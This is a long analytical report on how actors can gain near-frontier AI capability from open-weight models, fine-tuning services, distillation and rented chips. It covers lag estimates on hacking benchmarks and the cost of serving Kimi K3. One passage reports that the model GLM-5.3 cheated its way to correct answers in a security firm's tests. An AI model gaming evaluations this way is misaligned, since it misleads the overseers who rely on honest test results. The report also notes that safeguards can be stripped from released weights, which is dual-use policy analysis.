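# Reaching frontier AI capability through open weights, fine-tuning services and rented compute

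## What latent capability is and what turns it into real capability

Latent capability is capability that an actor does not have now but could gain, within a stated time and budget, by using products it can obtain. In artificial intelligence (AI), four products matter most: models that anyone can download, services that retrain a model for a customer, the outputs of stronger models, and computer chips rented by the hour. Only a few organisations can build a leading AI model from scratch, but many more can combine these products into a model that is nearly as capable, at a small fraction of the cost and after some delay.

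The definition of latent capability must specify an actor, a deadline and a budget. A company with its own researchers and a year to work has latent capability that a student with a laptop and a free weekend lacks, even though both can download the same model weights. Even with the weights, the student has real capability only after getting the model to run, adapting it to a task and handling any parts of the task that happen away from the computer.

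### How developers make and run a model

These models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. Together the weights determine how the model behaves, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers set a model's weights. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model for use, largely through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on much less data, such as radiological images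 or mathematics problems for which correct answers earn a reward. It needs far less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs.

Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data. "Compute" is the general word for processing power and the chips that supply it.

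Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its developer also publishes the data and code. A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner, so the company can monitor what customers do and cut off their access. Some safeguards against misuse are in the weights, because the model was trained to refuse certain requests. Others run on the server, so they are absent when a user runs the model on their own computer.

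A model's capability depends on more than its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, which lets a model work through a problem in steps before it answers. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, lets it use tools and pursue a task over many steps. Spending more on running the model can also help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they were allowed to process and produce more text. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning,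 rather than by how it behaves at release. The paper does not use the term "latent capability", but that is what it proposes judging.

### What a developer needs, and what an actor can buy instead

A developer who starts from nothing needs compute, data, algorithms, skilled staff and time. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of assembling these for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

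Of the five, compute contributes most to the gap between the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, and less capable models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the top of the range, and the compute used to train the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period.

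The findings are different at lower capability levels. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model that reached a modest fixed score, 15% after a correction for guessing. Among major developers, the compute it needed fell fiftyfold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to about 2.5 × 10²¹. With small developers included, the drop was nearly 8,000-fold, but I would not rely on that larger figure.

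The count covers only each model's own training. Mertens and colleagues list the use of stronger "teacher" models among the techniques that set developers apart, so part of the saving may depend on compute that someone else paid for.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and the performance effect raises the performance that a given budget buys. Because both operate at once, the largest investor reaches a new capability first, and smaller actors, eventually including individuals, reach it later.

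An actor who only waited for the access effect would wait a long time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, if the price of compute stays constant, a model that costs $200 million to train today would cost $1 million in a little over five years and $1,000 in nearly twelve. The products on the market shorten the wait because another party has already done the expensive work.

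| Product | What it mainly replaces | What the actor must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Pretraining, with its compute, data and research | Chips for inference and someone able to run the model |
| Fine-tuning service | Engineering staff and training software | Training examples and an account with the provider |
| Rented chips | Capital for hardware and buildings | Rent, engineers, and either data or a model to start from |
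| Outputs of a stronger model | Data that people would otherwise have to write | A model to train, compute, and access to the stronger model |

Downloaded weights save the most. In an earlier study of how companies could protect their weights from theft, RAND (2024) described weights as the culmination of everything that goes into training. Someone who obtains them needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and compute for inference (running the trained model). RAND compared a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with an inference cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

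Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions cases in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it spreads capability and does not by itself advance the frontier.

Training know-how is harder to use than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone holding a frontier model's weights can run it immediately, whereas a training method lets its holder build model after model, but only with enough compute, data and engineering talent. A small group gains much more from the weights, while a large laboratory may find the method worth more than any single model.

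### The comparison with nuclear latency

Nuclear weapons scholars have used a similar idea for decades. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan asked how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon, if it chose to, with the expertise and technology it has. A Texas A&M University project, *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, also defined latency as a length of time, one that takes into account the state's motivation and willingness to spend. Japan is a standard example. A speaker at UCLA explained that its power plants and fuel facilities serve a civilian industry but could also become the basis of a bomb programme.

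Much of this carries over to AI. In both fields the technology has ordinary uses, so possession proves little about intent. Latency is also a matter of degree, and New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* describes it as a continuum of closeness. Analysts also have to assess each component separately. Levite and Dalton write in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that intelligence services must establish the exact status of each piece a weapon requires. For AI, the pieces would be weights, chips, data and people.

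The ability to do something also doesn't mean that anyone will do it. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries with nuclear latency at some point between 1939 and 2012, but only ten states have ever built the bomb. Sagan complained that political scientists neglected the technical side while technical writers neglected the politics. Writers on AI can easily repeat the technical writers' mistake by pricing the chips without asking who wants to use them, and for what.

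The nuclear comparison does not hold for copying. The critical ingredient of a bomb is fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and an article in War on the Rocks treats the means to make it as the first requirement for a latent nuclear power. Each kilogram takes industrial effort to produce, and only one country can hold it at a time. Model weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy with almost no effort, leaving the original intact. Tse and colleagues note that a single release reaches every kind of actor at once, and that the developer can neither exclude some of them nor take the release back. South Africa dismantled the nuclear weapons it had built, but there is no equivalent way to undo the publication of a model.

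Chips are a closer match for fissile material. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) contrasts two pictures of AI. In the "Big Compute" picture, capable models need huge data centres, which are expensive, physical and hard to hide, so governments can regulate the models through the hardware. In the "Proliferation" picture, small and open-weight models spread beyond the reach of such rules. The two pictures describe different products, so both can be true.

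Estimates of delay also mean something different for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the AI frontier keeps moving. A bomb is a fixed goal, so a state that is a year away from one can get there in a year, while an actor that reaches last year's frontier in AI is still a year behind.

### Three actors

Estimates of latent capability often fail because they describe the actor vaguely. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found undefined labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", while some policies described no actor. Three actors serve as reference points here, with budgets that draw on the scale of attackers Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopted from RAND's earlier study.

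The lone novice is one person who has no training in machine learning but has a home computer, about $1,000 and a few days or weeks. The novice is weaker than RAND's lowest category, which includes people with the same budget but some professional knowledge of computer security.

The criminal group has about ten members with professional computing skills, up to $1 million and several months. It is close to RAND's middle category, which includes well-known hacker groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations. Its budget is large by the standards of political violence. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000.

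The laboratory is a company or state-backed institution with hundreds of millions of dollars, its own researchers and years to work. The spending of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows why the budget has to be so large. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in compute for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the company's total spending on hardware was well over $500 million.

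These three are a simplification, and misleading in one respect, because money, skill and organisation rise together across them but not in real people. Zhang scores actors separately on technical skill, knowledge of the field in which they mean to do harm, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One of the worked examples is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who has less than $1,000 and little experience with AI, but has laboratory access, real expertise and several months. Judged by budget alone, this student would be classed as the lone novice despite their expertise in biology.

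The actors also help one another, willingly or not. Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The novice's latent capability therefore depends partly on what the criminal group and the laboratory choose to release.

### A sum for the delay

A simple sum ties these pieces together:

delay behind the frontier = lag of the product + time to convert it

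The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Conversion is everything the actor must then do to make the open-weight model useful: obtain chips, get the model running, fine-tune it if necessary, and build the software around it. For example, if the lag is six months, which is near the short end of the estimates Zhang reports, and conversion takes two months, the actor has a level of performance around 1 September that a closed model first reached on 1 January.

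The same sum applies to the other products if "lag" means the wait until the product is on sale. For a fine-tuning service on a leading closed model, the lag may be close to zero, so nearly all the delay is conversion. An actor who trains a model from scratch on rented chips has no product to wait for but faces a very long conversion. Conversion time also varies far more between actors than lag does. The laboratory might need days, particularly if it already runs the previous version and only has to swap in new weights. The novice might never finish, in which case the capability stays latent.

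The lag also depends on whether it is measured from a model's first internal use or from its public release, because developers often use a model internally before they release it. If the company in the example had been using its closed model internally since the previous October, the actor would be eleven months behind the true frontier in September and eight months behind the public one.

Which of these numbers matters most depends on the threat. If the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as competent help with a particular kind of attack, the date the actor reaches that ability matters most, and frontier progress since then reduces the danger only if defenders have used it. If the actor is competing with someone who has the newest models, the gap matters more than the date.

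## How far the best downloadable models trail the frontier

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first closed model that reached the same test score and calculating the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

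Published figures for how far the open-weight models of 2026 trail the frontier range from about two months to ten. The result depends on which test the tester chooses, how hard they work for a good score, and which closed models they count and from which date.

### Which day counts

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on Raschka's index and was 93 days behind. The next strong release will cut the lag all at once, which is why Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that resets every release cycle. A lag measured on release day is therefore a low point, and an average over all days is higher even for the same models.

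Release dates can be ambiguous because developers sometimes announce a model before they release its weights. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but planned to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. An actor who needs the weights has to wait for the later date, and an error of two weeks is large when the lag is two months.

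### How much a noisy score can hide

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, starting in January 2023, and measured how many months the open-weight line lagged behind the closed one. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch gave as three months in its headline. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

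In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different procedure and found an average lag of four months. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

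That rule resolves uncertainty in the open-weight model's favor. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of that spring, shows why the difference is so large. It scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the strict rule, but it plausibly had under the lenient one.

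Epoch also reports the gap as a difference in score, which averaged 8 points. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a lag of four months can coincide with a difference in ability that took OpenAI more than eight months to make up.

Another index can give the same model a quite different lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, a lag of 9.8 months because it scored about the same as Claude 3 Opus on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On Epoch's index as of October 2025, DeepSeek V3 scored well above Claude 3 Opus, and closed models had first passed its score in September 2024, three and a half months before its release.

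### One model, seven comparisons

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026, is the best case for studying these differences because several organisations measured it within weeks. The broadest assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) relies on item response theory, a method developed for scoring human exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that model i solves task j is

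p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the scale it publishes, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would, with 400 points more, solve it about ten times in eleven. Because every task has its own difficulty, CAISI can compare models that took partly different tests.

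By this method, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2 overall. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, 187 days before GLM-5.2, so the overall lag was about six months. A separate fit on hacking tasks put GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026, so the lag on those tasks was 131 days, or a little over four months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Its developer, Z.ai, placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most.

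| Comparison | Closed model at about the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, private programming test | Below Opus 4.6 | More than 4 months |
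| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Part of the spread reflects real differences in what models are good at. GLM-5.2, for example, was relatively good at short hacking tasks. Skills outside programming can lag further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in September 2026 on a test of interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. But the two programming rows cover much the same skill and still differ by more than two months.

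### Public and private test items

Public benchmark items can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also tune a model towards them on purpose. Either can inflate the model's score, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with that. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points (75% to 81%) on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software faults to repair. It trailed by 36 points (42% to 78%) on PortBench, a private benchmark written by CAISI in which the task is to rewrite a program in another programming language.

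One pair of tests cannot prove the point, because PortBench may be harder and so distinguish better between good models. Some public tests no longer distinguish between them. On the three school-mathematics benchmarks that CAISI used, every model it compared scored between 95% and 100%, which is too close to the maximum to measure a lag meaningfully.

A wider comparison in 2026 covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, with about 110 data points. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

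This is the strongest evidence that public tests overstate the ability of open-weight models, though leaked or rehearsed items may not explain all of the difference. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, so that the questions do not reach the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. Developers of closed models also had some exposure to a few of the private tests, which would make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI's PortBench result avoids at least the hosting problem, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce scores that Z.ai had published.

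### The effort behind a score

Evaluators call getting a model's best performance, through better instructions, better tools or more attempts, elicitation. It can change a score by as much as a few months of progress would. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without them. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, in its own report and 24% in a joint report with AISI later that month.

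AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested and says its setup probably underestimates their maximum capability slightly. Anyone with the weights can keep improving the setup, so the lag for a skilled and patient actor may be shorter than AISI's figure.

The closed models had an advantage in these tests too, because CAISI switched off their server-side safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. For someone who wants help with an attack, the fair comparison might be between an open-weight model and a closed model that often refuses, and by that measure the open-weight model may not be behind.

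### Hacking

Governments have measured the lag in hacking with particular care because it is the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available without safeguards. AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience to ones that call for an expert with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

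AISI also built simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The one it describes in detail, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

The published range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than the other model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in The Last Ones, a simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the hacking frontier. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight, partly because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall halfway through an attack because it can't sustain a long plan, not because it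 lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

All the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

Kimi K3, the next candidate, looked close to the frontier on general tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. The two governments' evaluators jointly tested its hacking ability and got a different result.

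*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57%. The most serious outcome is full code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average.

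In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The evaluators call the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

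They did not convert these results into months, but a rough conversion is possible. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had placed level with a model from February. Kimi K3's 32% was below the 41% CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5, a model from April. If those scores are comparable, Kimi K3 was between three and six months behind when its weights were due in late July. That lag is ordinary, but the difference in ability was very large because the frontier had jumped in the meantime.

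A downloadable model soon made a similar jump. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's runs of ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 solved 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and the weights of GLM-5.3 were due at the end of August, so these results imply a lag of four to five months.

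Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that a rival's open release is dangerous, but CAISI, which has no such interest, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.3's success rate may overstate its skill, however, because *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it cheated in tests by the security company Irregular. Anthropic's results also can't be compared directly with those of the joint British and American test. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of attempts at Anthropic, whereas the best models in the joint test reached full code execution on nearly half the tasks.

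The lag was longer on a broader set of hacking benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from the article's date gives March or April, close to the announcement of Mythos Preview, while counting back from the release of the weights gives late January or February. The choice of starting date could therefore explain most of the disagreement with Anthropic's result.

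### Closed models that the public cannot use

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software, so studies of publicly available models leave it out. Raschka's study is one of these, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low because leading developers do not always release their most capable models.

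The size of this error is unknown, but any months of internal use before release come on top of the published lags.

### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

The clearest evidence that the lag has shrunk comes from AISI. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 showed a lag of 6 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI used only 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. However, the two ranges overlap, the later one is based on two models, and both cover only hacking.

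Epoch's general estimate of the gap, by contrast, rose from about three months to four. This isn't evidence that the gap grew, because four months is well inside the earlier estimate's confidence interval and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates.

Studies of the lag over longer periods disagree. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months, while the comparison across 17 benchmarks finds that it has grown since January 2025. The trend depends heavily on the starting point. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was far behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but its R1, released less than a month later, came unusually close. The lag therefore tends to fall in a series that starts with V3 and rise in one that starts with R1. On the fixed index that Raschka used, the lag at release showed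 no steady trend across four models. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A fixed index measures all past models with a single set of benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mistake, since every benchmark is a product of its era. Tests that suited older models become too easy for new ones, while new tests are too hard for the older models. Changing the tests over time solves that problem, but scores from different periods are then no longer directly comparable.

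All these estimates also leave out lags that have not ended, because a lag can only enter the average once an open-weight model has matched a closed one. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, no open-weight model had caught up with the advance it brought on a private set of programming tasks, although DeepSeek-R1 had matched o1-preview on several other tests after four months. An average of completed lags measures how old the frontier's level was when open-weight models reached it, but they may need longer to reach today's frontier if it followed a large jump.

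Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that they complete half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, a gap of 0.8 doublings, and the length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models (0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4). For open-weight models it was doubling every 3.9 months, so they would draw level in under eleven months if both rates held, which makes the projection fragile. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

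By November, forecasts had shifted to a widening gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said the lag of Chinese models, which include most of the best open-weight ones, could reach nine months if tighter limits on rented chips and on distillation slow the Chinese laboratories down. The article gives no calculation for that figure. As evidence that the gap is widening, it cites the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47.

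That 18-point gap is hard to compare with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the tests in its index. The gap was 6 points in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and 3 points at the start of September. Anthropic's newer model also accounts for part of the change. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro looks further behind on the revised index than on Raschka's. It scored 47, below the 53 that Fable 5.1 scored on the revised index in the autumn, so its lag on that index was longer than three months, unless the index changed again in between.

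Measurements from late 2026 all put the best open-weight model well under nine months behind the frontier on general tests. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. American open-weight models were further behind. Amazon released the weights of the strongest, Ergo, on 1 December, and it scored 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

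## The hardware and money needed to run a downloaded model

A downloaded model is a set of very large files. To run it at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory next to its processors. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, is a good example because chipmakers and hosting companies have documented in detail what it takes to run.

### From file to working model

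Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a common format, they would take up about 5.6 TB. Moonshot stores most of them at four bits each, which gives

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 TB

The released files are somewhat larger, at 1.56 TB. According to AMD (2026), a chipmaker, about 1,446 GB of this is four-bit weights and the scaling factors needed to interpret them, and most of the rest is in 16-bit form. Storing a weight in fewer bits means rounding it, which can make the model less accurate. Moonshot limited this loss of accuracy by training the model to work with four-bit weights from the start of fine-tuning, according to NVIDIA, another chipmaker.

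Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 92 of its 93 layers, most of the weights belong to 896 small sub-networks called experts, and the layer selects 16 of them for each token. Two more experts process every token. Processing a token uses about 103 billion weights in all, under 4% of the total. A model performs roughly two operations per weight it uses, so each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP instead of the 5.6 × 10¹² it would take if the model used every weight.

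This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts in every layer. The unused experts could stay on a disk until needed, but this would be slow. The 16 of 896 experts used for each token total about 26 GB across all layers. A fast disk that reads 7 GB per second would take almost four seconds to supply them for one token, and about two hours for an answer of 2,000 tokens. Keeping frequently used experts in memory would help somewhat. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a program that slowly ran a model of about this size with only 25 GB of memory. The memory on AMD's MI355X chip delivers 8 TB per second, over a thousand times as much as such a disk.

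Processing text also takes memory, because a model saves intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In Kimi K3, only 24 of the 93 layers save results for every token, and the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. By AMD's figures, each of the 24 layers stores 576 one-byte numbers per token, so a text of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes about 14.5 GB. If all 93 layers worked that way, the same text would take 56 GB.

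AMD fitted the model onto eight MI355X chips with 288 GB of memory each, or 2.3 TB in all. Each chip holds about 205 GB of weights, and one text of maximum length takes up another 15 GB or so per chip. That leaves roughly a quarter of the memory for overheads and other users' texts.

The eight chips also need fast links between them. Each holds a slice of every expert, so they must combine their partial results in every layer before the next layer starts. Chips with less memory make this harder because the model needs more of them. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a minimum of 16 Nvidia B200 chips, while eight of the newer B300 chips are enough. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, used 32 of the older H100 chips.

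Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips because, as Hyperstack explains, inference becomes more efficient when more chips share fast links. Spread over 64 chips, the weights take up only about 24 GB on each, leaving most of the memory for users' texts. The chips can then process tokens for many users each time they read the weights. The recommendation is for serving many customers cheaply, and a single user can manage with eight chips.

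Serving software loads the weights, divides them among the chips and handles requests. Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, could run Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, according to vLLM and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). On 16 Nvidia chips, vLLM produced 118 tokens per second for a single user. It reached 370 with a small draft model, which guesses several tokens ahead so that Kimi K3 can check them all in one pass.

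Getting a first answer can be quick, and Hyperstack's server was running eleven minutes after launch. Serving many people well takes more engineering. Umans, a small hosting company, describes its first working setup as "a lab result, not a product" in *Kimi K3 from day zero*.

### Renting chips or paying by the token

A month has about 730 hours, so eight chips rented for a month come to 5,840 chip-hours. In October 2026, Thunder Compute, which also rents out chips, found public prices for the B300 ranging from $7.10 an hour at the cloud company Modal to $17.80 at Amazon. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) gives average July prices for the other two recent chips. The H100 price below is Hyperstack's rate for machines that it can take back at any time.

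| Chips that can hold Kimi K3 | Price per chip-hour | Rent for a month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 AMD MI355X | $4.71 | $27,500 |
| 8 Nvidia B300, cheapest listed | $7.10 | $41,500 |
| 32 Nvidia H100, interruptible | $2.00 | $46,700 |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | $7.80 | $91,100 |
| 8 Nvidia B300, Amazon | $17.80 | $104,000 |

The cheapest B300 price may be hard to get. Narahari (2026), in *B300 Rental Cost in 2026*, puts the August market median at $8.31 per GPU-hour, or about $48,500 a month for eight GPUs. In the spring of 2026, buyers with enough money could not always rent chips, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs.

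Alternatively, a hosting company can run the open-weight model on its own chips and charge by the token. In November 2026, the *MoonshotAI* page on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts, listed 19 companies offering Kimi K3. A typical price was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the lowest output price was $9.50. Buyers who can wait pay less. Doubleword charges $11.25 per million output tokens when it doesn't have to deliver them immediately.

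For someone working alone, paying a hosting provider per token is far cheaper than renting chips. One user generating text nonstop at 118 tokens per second would produce 310 million tokens in a month. At $15 per million, those would cost about $4,650, plus a charge for input. Renting the cheapest eight B300 chips costs $41,500 a month, whether or not anyone uses them.

Sharing a server among many requests lowers the cost per token, but renting the chips can still cost more than buying the same tokens from a host. Lambda, another company that rents out chips, ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200 chips, handling 32 requests at a time. The server produced 298 output tokens per second and read about 1,190 input tokens per second. Running nonstop for a month, it would produce 784 million output tokens and read 3.1 billion input tokens. A host would charge about $21,200 for these at the typical price, less than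 a quarter of the $91,100 needed to rent the chips for that month.

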